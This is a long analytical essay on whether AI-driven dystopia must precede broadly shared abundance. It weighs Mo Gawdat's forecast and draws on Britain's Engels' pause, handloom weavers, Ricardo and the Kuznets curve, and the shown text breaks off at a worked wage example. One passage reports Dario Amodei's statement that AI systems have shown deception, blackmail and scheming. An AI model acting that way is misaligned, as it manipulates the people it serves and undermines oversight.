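# Dystopian and utopian trajectories for advanced AI, and whether one must come before the other

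## What it means to say that dystopia comes before utopia

Many forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) predict some years of lost jobs, concentrated power and social strain, followed by an age of plenty. Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, gave a widely reported version in August 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. He expected a dystopia of 12 to 15 years, with a clear slide into it in 2027, and then a utopia, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). The sequence claim is the general idea that a bad period comes, or must come, before most people benefit. It combines several predictions, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

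### Gawdat's forecast

Gawdat thinks AI magnifies what people already want, and that the people in charge of it want money and power, so he does not blame AI itself. In his account, companies and states are in a prisoner's dilemma, which he calls the first dilemma. Each fears losing its position if a rival leads in AI, so each races, although all of them would be safer if nobody did.

The economic part of the argument is about wages. Gawdat describes capitalism as "labor arbitrage", or paying someone a dollar to make what sells for two. Once software can do the mental work and robots the physical work (he expected the robots within three to five years), the owners no longer need the workers. Steven Bartlett, the podcast's host, objected that new jobs would appear, such as running breathwork retreats, as his girlfriend does. Gawdat granted the example, but asked how many such jobs there are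 compared with accounting jobs, and who pays for the retreats. The retreats depend on customers with salaries, who may well be accountants. Governments might replace the salaries with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. But the money would come from taxes on the owners of AI, and Gawdat expects them to see the recipients as a cost and push the payment down, perhaps to nothing.

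He also expects freedom to shrink. A $3,000 drone can now threaten a warship, so the powerful have new reasons to fear the weak. He predicts the powerful will respond with surveillance and forced compliance.

Gawdat expects the dystopia to end when leaders hand their decisions over to AI. He thinks all of them eventually will, because those who keep decisions in human hands will lose to rivals whose AI decides faster. He calls this the second dilemma and expects it to save people. His reason is a "minimum energy principle": intelligence brings order to chaos, greater intelligence does so with less waste, and killing people is wasteful.

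In the same interview, Gawdat said that there was "no escaping" a short-term dystopia and that changing course was "completely within our hands". He seems to have meant that people could change course but won't, since he added that humanity lacks the awareness to act. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, he called the dystopia inevitable because it has already begun, but thought people could still change its length and severity, so that it might be only a blip. A treaty could cut it short, and states might sign one out of fear of mutual destruction or because they all gain from pooling the work, as they do at the physics laboratory CERN.

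Gawdat's dates deserve little weight. He offers no model to support his figure of 12 to 15 years, and in the Info-Tech interview he placed the handover to AI first 12 to 15 years away, then 5 to 7 years away, "maybe 12 years at most". He also said that anyone who claims to know the future is arrogant. In 2026 he kept to 2027 as the turning point. Infobae's *Un ex directivo de Google advirtió sobre la concentración de poder* (2026) reports that he expected the first drastic effects from that year, with up to 30% of jobs in some sectors at risk by 2028, and insisted that political will could soften them. In September he told a conference in Barcelona that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027. According to Βλαχάκης's *Mo Gawdat* (2026), he conceded there that AI had so far replaced mainly call-centre staff, and that several of the companies involved had lost customers and brought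 people back.

### What the words mean

A dystopian period is a stretch of years in which AI raises output but most people lose income, power or trustworthy social ties. Because output must rise, an ordinary depression does not qualify, nor does a war that ruins everyone. "Utopia" here means only broadly shared gains: most people are much better off and keep a say in how society is run. Gawdat's own utopia may not meet this standard. He expects almost everything to be free, but he also sees no alternative to AI leaders who make the decisions, which could leave people without a vote that matters.

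Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses a similar term, "powerful AI", in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. AGI could be enough to remove most people's bargaining power at work, but Gawdat's exit needs something closer to a benevolent superintelligence.

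As of December 2026, AI has passed the best humans in some kinds of work and falls well short in others. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the evaluator METR, found that the best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But on real freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 matched human professionals only 41% of the time, by Anthropic's own figures in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

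### Four claims inside one

Write D for a dystopian period and G for broadly shared gains that arrive sooner or later. Talk about the sequence runs together four claims:

- Inevitability: a bad period will come. P(D), the probability of D, is close to 1.
- Necessity: good outcomes cannot come without a bad period. P(G | not D), the probability of G if D never happens, is close to 0.
- Sufficiency: the bad period leads to the good one. P(G | D) is close to 1.
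- Preclusion: the bad period destroys the chance of a good one. P(G | D) is close to 0.

If the bad period is inevitable and sufficient to bring about broadly shared gains, we get Gawdat's story. If it is inevitable but precludes those gains, nothing good follows it. If it is necessary for those gains but also precludes them, they are impossible whether or not the bad period comes.

A mechanism that works in much the same way under different governments, with early signs in many countries, would be evidence that dystopia must come first. A single country that adopted advanced AI widely and kept its median income, elections and public trust intact would be strong evidence against it. So far the signs are partial. Gawdat said in 2026 that the first effect would be frozen hiring more than layoffs. According to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute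 and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend predicts, and attributed the gap to hiring that never happened. But the report treats AI only as a possible cause, and a shortfall in office jobs is much less severe than most people losing income or power.

Amodei also calls the coming passage "turbulent and inevitable", but he means that the danger is inevitable, and he thinks the odds of overcoming it are good if people act decisively and carefully. He adds that the belief in inevitable doom is false and self-fulfilling. This complicates collecting evidence on inevitability, because a forecast of doom can make doom more likely if it persuades people to give up, or less likely if it frightens them into action.

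Necessity is the hardest of the four to establish, since a single counterexample refutes it. A defender has to show that reforms could not have happened without a crisis, not just that crises have often come before them. The relevant record includes technologies whose gains spread without a long bad period, and cases like Engels' pause, the decades of early British industrialisation in which output per worker grew much faster than wages. Gawdat does not seem to hold the necessity claim, because his CERN-style treaty would lead to abundance without a catastrophe. He does come close to treating the handover to AI as necessary. *AI is gutting workforces* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes him as calling the replacement of "evil people at the top" by AI the only way to a better place.

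For dystopia to be sufficient for utopia, there must be a mechanism by which the bad period brings about its own end. One way to test a proposed mechanism is to ask whether it would still work without the suffering. In Gawdat's story it would, because leaders hand over control to AI as a result of competing with each other, and everyone else's misery plays no part. So even in his account, dystopia accompanies the transition to utopia but does not cause it.

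The last step of his story, where AI in charge turns out to be kind, is also weak. Efficiency describes how an AI pursues a goal, so an AI with a bad goal could be efficient too. Bartlett made roughly this point when he asked whether an efficient AI would object to people's demands on health services, and Gawdat agreed that it would. Amodei reports in his essay that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and scheming, but he doesn't think hostile AI is probable from first principles either. The goals such systems will have are an open empirical question, which an argument from entropy can't settle.

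In *The Great Workplace Transition fails without new economic systems*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel worries that dystopia could preclude utopia. He thinks a post-scarcity world may lie ahead, but that mass job loss without safety nets could cause upheaval that prevents us from reaching it. Evidence of preclusion would be damage that outlasts its cause, such as institutions that do not recover or rulers who no longer need the public. Gawdat borrows an example from the film *Elysium*, in which an elite with machines to do all its work withdraws behind protection and stops paying for everyone else.

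Goertzel's claim is weaker than strict preclusion, because he says only that a bad period could derail the good one. That version is easier to defend, and it is enough to justify trying to avoid D. It is also easy to miss in the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P(D) is 0.7, and that the chance of broadly shared gains is 0.4 after a dystopian period and 0.8 without one. Then

P(G) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52.

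More than half of the good futures (0.28 out of 0.52) come after a dystopia, even though the dystopia halves the chance of reaching one. An observer in one of those futures could easily conclude that the hard years were worth it. Conditional probabilities can also mislead in the other direction, because rapid AI progress might cause both the bad years and the later abundance without either causing the other. Someone deciding whether to prevent D needs to know what preventing it would do, and they can't infer that from correlations across futures or past centuries.

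### Dystopias that end and dystopias that do not

A dystopia is recoverable if it has a real chance of ending and unrecoverable if it has none. The distinction comes from work on existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential to develop well. The loss of potential includes futures where nobody dies. Bostrom's examples include permanent stagnation and "flawed realisation", in which civilisation reaches technological maturity in a form that wastes most of what it could have been.

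Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes how he further divides dystopias into undesired ones, which nobody wants, enforced ones, which some people want, and desired ones, which most or all of the inhabitants want. Gawdat's *Elysium* would be an enforced dystopia. A desired dystopia would be harder to notice because hardly anyone living in it would complain.

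Ord sets a very high bar. A society with low wages, heavy surveillance and a few trillionaires can still hold a great deal of value, so most dystopian periods in the sense used above would fall far short of it. But they would still do harm. Goertzel fears a "lost generation" of people in the middle of their careers who cannot learn new work as fast as the old work disappears, and the prospect of recovery would be little comfort to someone who is 50 when a 15-year dystopia begins.

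The border between recoverable and unrecoverable dystopias is less sharp than the words suggest. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the candidate definitions and finds the notion unclear. A catastrophe could be judged by how things actually turn out or by the prospects at the time, and a definition based on prospects could count a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If a dictatorship has one chance in a thousand of ever ending, the potential for a good future remains, but almost all of its expected value is gone. Nobody could verify that the chance of recovery is exactly zero, so in practice "unrecoverable" has to mean "very unlikely to recover". A society would cross that border through lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

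### The shapes a trajectory can take

*Long-term trajectories of human civilization* sorts possible futures into four types: a lasting status quo, catastrophe, radical technological transformation, and expansion into space. A different set of trajectories matters more over the next few decades.

Elon Musk predicts steady improvement. He told The Economist that by 2036 AI and robots will produce so much that money will not matter. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* that the investor Vinod Khosla replied that this holds "only if the politics permits". Khosla expects a less steady near term, with five years of rising productivity and cost cutting followed by a deflationary decade. In a harsher version, the gains arrive, but a war, an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI then destroys them.

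A temporary decline and a permanent one can look the same at first. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) shows this in an economic model with two cases, both of which begin with rising inequality. If AI stays a tool, inequality and AI's share of income jump at first and then fall back towards their earlier levels. If AI can replace human cognitive work so broadly that human thinking is no longer essential to production, the income of labour tends to zero relative to the income of physical capital. AI's share may soar for a while, but it eventually shrinks relative to physical capital too, so the lasting winners are the owners of things like computers and robots. In this case, the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) has no tendency to recover, and most people would live on what they own or what governments pay them.

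The remaining shape is a split, in which some groups or countries prosper and others do not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats radical shared abundance as possible but warns that huge gains could stay in a few hands. Gawdat, in the interview that Infobae covered, feared that Latin America and Africa would remain permanently dependent on other people's technology. In a split, world output per person could rise every year while most countries lived through a dystopian period, so any claim about "most people" has to name the population it covers.

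Where a society ends up may depend on the order of earlier events, and not only on its technology and resources. This is called path dependence. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people will pay more to avoid dying as they get richer, so a society that received AI's wealth before facing its catastrophic risks would handle those risks more cautiously. If that is right, getting the wealth first is safer than Gawdat's sequence. William MacAskill's "viatopia", an intermediate society well placed to steer towards a very good future, reflects a similar concern with order.

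The probabilities attached to the four claims are a way of stating positions precisely, and nobody has measured them. The future of AI is a case of deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or the value of the outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) finds that even within a single school of thought, expectations about work run from a smooth transition with net job creation to nearly full unemployment worldwide.

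### Two older sequence claims

Karl Marx made a famous claim of this kind. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), he argued that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, which makes capitalism a necessary stage on the way to communism. In *Capital* (1867), he came close to arguing that capitalism is also sufficient to bring about its own overthrow, because it gathers wealth into fewer hands, deepens the misery of workers, and trains and unites them into the class that will overthrow it. But he gave up strict necessity in 1881, when the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich asked him whether Russia had to go through capitalism. He replied that his account of how capitalism arose applied to Western Europe, and that the Russian village commune might serve as a starting point for social renewal.

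John Maynard Keynes described a gentler transition in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published as the Great Depression was setting in. He called technological unemployment a temporary phase of maladjustment, and predicted that within a century living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times higher and the working week perhaps fifteen hours. He also made a necessity claim, that people would have to go on treating greed as useful for another hundred years because nothing else would lead them out of scarcity. Rich countries have since grown about as much as Keynes expected, but most of their full-time workers still work more than thirty hours a week.

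## Britain's Industrial Revolution as a precedent

People who expect a bad period before a good one often point to Britain between about 1780 and 1840. In the popular version, which Fortune (2026) repeated in an article about the AI boom, productivity soared while pay stood still for more than 50 years. The economic historian Robert Allen named those decades Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers. Historians disagree about how deep the pause was and what caused it, and some doubt that workers' share of national income fell at all.

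### Allen's finding

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker with the real wage, which is the wage adjusted for the cost of living. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, the real wage grew faster, rising by 123% while output per worker rose by 90%.

The difference went to profits. Allen estimates that capital's share of national income rose from about 23% around 1780 to 38.5% around 1840, while labour's fell from 55% to 49%. The share going to landowners as rent fell more, from 21% to 12.5%. The return on capital roughly doubled, from near 10% a year in the late 18th century to more than 20% by the middle of the 19th.

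In these figures the average wage stagnates but does not fall. So if a dystopian period requires most people to lose something, the case for calling this one dystopian has to rest on what happened in particular trades, inside the factories and in the new industrial towns, and not on average pay alone.

### How the pause could end itself

Allen explains both the stagnation and the recovery with a growth model. Output depends on capital, land and "effective" labour, which is the number of workers multiplied by a productivity index. Each year the capital stock loses 2.4% to wear and gains whatever the country invests. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so all investment comes out of profits and rents:

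I/Y = 0.196 × (profit share) + 0.138 × (rent share),

where I/Y is investment as a fraction of national income.

After 1800, enough industries used the new machines to affect the whole economy. Each worker could produce more, which in the model has the same effect as a sudden increase in the workforce, leaving too little capital to go round. Factories needed equipment, and the towns growing around them needed houses and infrastructure. Scarce capital earns a higher return, but whether it also takes a bigger share of national income depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. A shortage of capital raises capital's share if the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1. Allen estimates it at about 0.2 for 1810, so profits took a much larger share.

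The higher profits then fund the missing capital. With Allen's income shares, the equation gives investment of about 7.5% of national income around 1780 and 9.3% around 1840, though actual investment reached about 11%. By mid-century, capital had caught up with effective labour, and wages then rose along with productivity.

This supports the sequence claim much better than Gawdat's story does, because the bad period helps bring about its own end. Low wages leave room for high profits, and the profits become the capital that later raises wages. Allen also comes close to claiming that the bad period was necessary. He writes that wage growth in line with productivity was "not a viable option", since income had to move to the people who saved.

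But that necessity depends on British conditions. When Allen reruns the model without population growth, the pause disappears, because Britain no longer has to equip and house so many extra workers. Population growth can't be the whole cause, though, since it continued just as fast after 1860 while wages rose. The model also has no government that taxes and invests, no foreign lenders and no workers with savings. Any of these could in principle have supplied capital without such a large shift of income to property owners.

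Allen set the model's parameters using income shares from only 1770 and 1860, and the model still gets the timing of the changes in between about right. This is a real test, but an easier one than it sounds, because Allen had estimates of national output for only five of the years between 1760 and 1860 and interpolated the rest.

### The handloom weavers

Averages hide what happened to the people whose work the machines took over. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) follow the weavers who made cotton cloth at home on hand-operated looms. Spinning machines at first raised these weavers' incomes. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795, so yarn became cheap and demand for weavers rose. From about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for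 a four-day week. The trade was easy to learn and took little money to enter, and thousands of people joined it, including many spinners who had lost their work to machines.

Handloom weavers' pay then collapsed. Their average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when they were about a quarter of their peak. A parliamentary committee of 1835 reported that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The committee was responding to weavers' petitions, which gave its witnesses a reason to exaggerate, but the wage records also show a decline, as do the accounts of observers who had no sympathy for the weavers.

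Few weavers left the trade, and Britain had about 240,000 of them in both 1820 and 1831. The historian David Landes argued that they stayed because they would not give up their independence for factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other work. Factory weaving employed only 11,000 people in 1820, and the mills preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Factory workers did not share in the boom either. Their average pay was 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 pence in 1820. The law barred workers from bargaining collectively, while factory owners could agree not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 privies.

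For this group, the early Industrial Revolution was dystopian in the sense used here. They lost both their income and control over their working day while their industry was booming.

It is less clear how much of this the power loom caused. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a May 2026 summary of the research, dates the spread of the power loom to 1800–1820 and attributes the collapse in wages to it. The counts in Acemoglu and Johnson's paper don't fit that account well. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against 240,000 handloom weavers. It had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, so most were installed after weavers had lost more than half their pay. The number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, so overcrowding probably explains much of the early fall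 in wages, and the power loom then prevented a recovery. Machines were partly responsible for the overcrowding, because mechanised spinning had drawn so many people into weaving.

### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He took this back in 1821 in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

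The chapter gives the example of a capitalist who has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 supports workers. One year he sets half the workers to building a machine. By the end, he owns a machine worth £7,500, and the other workers have produced £7,500 worth of food and other necessities instead of the usual £15,000. He takes his normal profit of £2,000 from the £7,500 of necessities, which leaves £5,500 to employ workers where he used to have £13,000. He is no poorer, but more than half of his workers are out of a job.

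Ricardo did not want the state to discourage machinery. Acemoglu and Johnson note that the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues read his chapter as predicting an eventual recovery, in which higher productivity raises saving and then demand for labour. On that reading, Ricardo described much of Allen's mechanism in 1821.

The writer John Barton had made a similar argument about machines to Ricardo in 1817, but Ricardo rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson infer that events, rather than theory, later changed his mind. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and joined its committee on the Poor Laws, which heard that many workers could not live on their wages. That August, the authorities violently broke up a demonstration in Manchester, where perhaps 60,000 people had gathered to call for political reform. Weavers' grievances had contributed to the protest, and its suppression became known as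 the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson's inference is plausible but circumstantial, and they concede that nobody has identified when Ricardo changed his mind.

Ricardo also wrote in an 1821 letter that if machines could do all the work that people do, there would be no demand for labour.

### The dispute over wages and prices

Historians agree that weavers' wages collapsed, but they dispute how the average worker fared. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* dates the modern debate to a 1949 paper by T. S. Ashton, who concluded that real wages rose after 1820. It also reports that most economic historians think incomes became more unequal between 1790 and 1840, though they differ on how much.

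*Pessimism Perpetuated* (Feinstein 1998), a pessimist account, estimates that a typical working-class family in the 1850s was less than 15% better off than one in the 1780s. The estimate uses new series for earnings and the cost of living, adjusted for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, estimates that real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851, compared with 21% in Feinstein's series.

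Their figures for money wages are almost the same, so the dispute is about prices, largely the price of bread. Clark thinks that the quality of bread fell, so he estimates the price of a constant-quality loaf from the price of wheat. Allen prefers the recorded bread prices, because the law defined a standard loaf, and he has other explanations for why bread and wheat prices diverged, such as better milling. Allen combined what he considered the best parts of both indices and found that real wages rose 25% from 1815 to 1851, which is close to Feinstein's result. Acemoglu and Johnson agree with Allen. They seem right, since Clark has no direct evidence that bread got worse. Even with Clark's index, Allen finds a pause in wage growth, though a milder one.

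Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, raises a more damaging objection. He starts by correcting Allen's numbers. Allen's method should give growth in output per worker of 39% from 1780 to 1840, not 46%. The 12% for wages is Feinstein's figure, and Allen's own index gives 18%. These corrections reduce the ratio of output growth to wage growth from nearly four to one to about two to one.

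Crafts then separates two kinds of real wage. Dividing money wages by the cost of living gives the consumption wage, or what workers could buy. Dividing them by the average price of everything Britain produced gives the product wage, or what workers cost their employers relative to the goods they made. Living standards depend on the consumption wage, but the labour share depends on the product wage:

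labour share = (product wage) / (output per worker).

Allen had to use the consumption wage for both purposes because nobody had yet published the price series he needed. In the newer data, the product wage rose by 34% between 1800 and 1840, and output per worker rose by 26%. If the labour share was 55.8% in 1800, it rose to about 59% in 1840 (55.8 × 1.34/1.26). The table gives the shares of national income, in per cent, around 1780 and 1840.

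| Estimate | Labour | Land | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 55.3 → 49.0 | 21.4 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 38.5 |
| Crafts | 56.8 → 59.2 | 21.4 → 12.5 | 21.8 → 28.3 |
| Clark | 60.3 → 64.5 | 18.6 → 10.8 | 21.1 → 24.7 |

If Crafts is right, the new rich gained at the expense of the old rich. Workers' purchasing power still grew more slowly than their output. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose 44%, while consumption earnings rose 27%. The lag in living standards looks real, though much smaller than popular accounts suggest.

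Crafts's figures weaken Allen's explanation. Profits could still have financed the new capital, because their share of income rose in every set of estimates. But in Crafts's figures that rise matches the fall in the landlords' share, so wage stagnation no longer looks necessary for the later recovery.

### War, dear bread and slow growth

High food prices are a likely explanation for the workers' missing gains if employers did not keep them. Allen's index gives bread and flour 28.5% of a working-class budget and clothing 8%. Machines made cotton cloth cheap, but this did little for people who spent most of their money on food. Britain also exported much of the cloth. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44% between 1801 and 1840, so foreign customers got part of the benefit.

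Several historians blame the pause on events that had little to do with machines. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised farm prices at the start of the century. The Corn Laws then kept food expensive until 1846 by taxing imported grain, and cheap American grain brought relief after 1870. Allen knows these arguments but treats the events as incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. That is not a strong reason to set them aside, since a model can fit the data while leaving out a real cause. Expensive food would also produce the gap that Crafts finds between the two kinds of wage. The more of the damage war and tariffs caused, the less we can learn from Britain about the effects of new technology alone.

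Faster population growth also put pressure on wages. The growth rate tripled, from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise in wages was a good result.

There was also little growth to share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. Steam power contributed only about 0.02 percentage points a year to that growth from 1800 to 1830, because early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed just 13.4% of workers. Slow growth in output explains why wages rose slowly, but not why they rose more slowly than output.

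### ITIF's case against the pause

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has used some of these points to argue against pessimism about AI. Its *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, from December 2025, calls the story of a fifty-year wait "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong".

"Contested" is fair. Mint's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* likewise reports that economic historians now play down the size of the pause. But ITIF's evidence does not support "simply wrong". Its figures for slow productivity growth resemble Crafts's, and in Crafts's data workers' purchasing power still lagged behind output. It quotes an article, apparently a 1983 study by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, that found large gains after 1820. Feinstein's later estimates cut those gains sharply,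 and starting in 1820 leaves out the years when weavers lost the most. ITIF also cites a finding that the labour share changed little between 1820 and 1870. That may well be true, but workers can receive a stable share of income and still hardly be able to afford bread.

ITIF argues on theoretical grounds that competition forced firms with new machines to cut prices, so owners could not keep the gains. Competition did make cloth cheap, but even in Crafts's estimates the profit rate rose from 9.8% in 1770 to 16.9% in 1860.

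The war debt and poor harvests that ITIF rightly mentions help explain why workers did badly, but don't show that they did well. Allen coined the phrase "Engels's pause" in 2009, but ITIF attributes it to Engels and treats that as a reason to distrust it. The estimates behind the phrase come from wage and price records, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of Engels.

### The Kuznets curve

In *Economic Growth and Income Inequality* (1955), the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises in the early stages of industrialisation, levels off and later falls. Britain's experience would then be typical. On a graph this pattern looks like an upside-down U, which economists call the Kuznets curve.

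Part of Kuznets's explanation was that people move from poor farms to richer towns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone on a farm earns 1 and everyone in a town earns 3. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.15 when 10% of people live in towns, 0.27 when 40% do and 0.06 when 90% do. Inequality rises and then falls just because people move, and nobody's income drops. So a country could follow the Kuznets curve without going through a dystopian period.

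Kuznets had data for the United States, Britain and parts of Germany, and almost all of it covered the fall in inequality. In Britain, the top 5% received 46% of income in 1880, 43% shortly before the First World War and 24% in 1947. In the United States, the share of the top fifth of families fell from 55% in 1929 to 44% after the Second World War. He had very little data on the rise, and his suggestion that inequality in England widened between about 1780 and 1850 was mostly a guess. He described the paper as perhaps 5% empirical information and 95% speculation.

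The Kuznets curve has held up badly as a general law. In the 1990s, Klaus Deininger and Lyn Squire followed individual countries over time and found no upside-down U in most of them. Taiwan and South Korea industrialised fast with fairly low inequality. Thomas Piketty, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, attributed much of the fall that Kuznets had observed to two world wars, the Depression and high taxes on the rich, none of which growth brings about by itself. Since about 1980, inequality has risen again in most rich countries. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the real wages of less educated American workers have fallen over this period, and attribute part of the decline to automation.

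This matters for whether a bad period ends on its own. In Allen's model it does, once enough capital has accumulated. Acemoglu and Johnson think British workers became better off because technology began to create new tasks for them, in railways and then in engineering and clerical work, and because they gained bargaining power. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) also finds that new tasks did more for wages after the middle of the century. But average real wages were already rising steadily by the late 1830s, before the new tasks were widespread and before most working men could vote, which fits this explanation poorly. The explanation fits the cotton mills better, because real pay there barely rose until about 1850.

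The same question has come up in China. World Journal's *AI愈強工作愈少？* reports that an article in the Communist Party's *Study Times* warned of a "new Engels' pause", and that the economist Huang Yiping of Peking University then argued that public policy has to produce the turning point of the Kuznets curve, after which inequality is supposed to fall. Recent decades give him some support, since inequality rose in rich countries after 1980 even though they had passed the supposed turning point long before.

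### How far the precedent reaches

The British precedent is most useful as a warning about what can happen to particular groups. A technology can enrich a country and still ruin hundreds of thousands of people. The recovery may come too late for them, as it could have for a weaver who was 25 in 1806 and almost 60 by 1840.

The British case is weak evidence that a dip is necessary. Britain is only one country, and it mechanised during a population boom and a long war, then taxed imported food. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that factories could have run with shorter hours and safer conditions, so some of the harm came from avoidable choices. The case doesn't support Gawdat's timetable either, since British wages lagged behind output for about 60 years, not 12 to 15.

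AI also differs from the power loom in ways that could make a bad period worse. When machines took over spinning, weaving absorbed the spinners. AGI could do most of the new tasks that might otherwise employ the people it displaces, which comes close to the extreme case in Ricardo's letter. The recovery Allen describes might not happen either, because it depended on capital being a poor substitute for labour. If AI and robots push the elasticity of substitution above 1, accumulating capital lowers the labour share instead of restoring it.

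Speed is another difference. The number of power looms took about 20 years to grow from a few thousand to 100,000, and even that was too fast for the weavers to adjust. Infobae's *El apocalipsis del empleo a lo largo de la historia* (2026) cites the economist Robert Gordon's finding that since 1300 income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than 2.5% a year. It argues that technology has always spread too slowly to cause prolonged mass unemployment. If AI put millions of people out of work within a few years, it would have no precedent in Britain or anywhere else.

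Other differences should make a bad period milder or easier to avoid. Britain had little growth to share, whereas AI that can do most work would produce a lot of it. Rich countries no longer have fast-growing populations to house and equip, and in Allen's simulations that change alone removes the pause. Workers there can also vote, join unions and claim unemployment benefits, none of which a Lancashire weaver in 1820 could count on.

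## How the gains from AI could become concentrated

Britain's wage pause ended once capital had become plentiful and people had found new kinds of work, but AI could prevent a similar recovery. Economists have modelled AI's effect on wages, with results ranging from endless growth to collapse within a few years.

### Lost tasks and new tasks

Many of these models build on the task model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from 2018 onwards. In that model, production consists of many tasks, and a person or a machine does each one, whichever is cheaper.

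Suppose a law firm buys software to review contracts. The software takes over work that junior lawyers used to do, which is called displacement. The firm can charge less and attract more clients, so it needs more people for the jobs the software can't do, such as negotiating. This is the productivity effect. There may also be new tasks for people, such as checking the software's reviews, and economists call the arrival of such tasks reinstatement.

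When automation displaces workers, their share of income falls, but their wages can still rise if it increases productivity enough. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace a worker but saves the employer very little. A highly productive machine can be better for wages than a mediocre one, provided that there is still work for people to do.

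Reinstatement doesn't necessarily help the people who lost their old tasks. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation, and only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, while about 60% of the growing employment is in the highest-paid two-fifths. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential.

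### A worked example of a wage dip

If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity of substitution is about 2. If they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour matters. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, so as hammers multiply, each is worth less and the labour needed to use them is worth more. The elasticity in this case is below 1, and more capital raises labour's share of income. Robots that need no operator would stay useful as they multiplied. The elasticity would then be above 1, and more capital would lower labour's share.

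Here is an example with invented numbers. Let output be

Y = (a√K + (1 − a)√L)²,

where K is capital, L is labour and a measures how much of the work capital does. The elasticity in this formula is 2. Set L = 1. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is (1 − a)√Y. Automation then raises a from 0.4 to 0.8.

| | a | K | Output | Wage | Labour share |
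|---|---|---|---|---|---|
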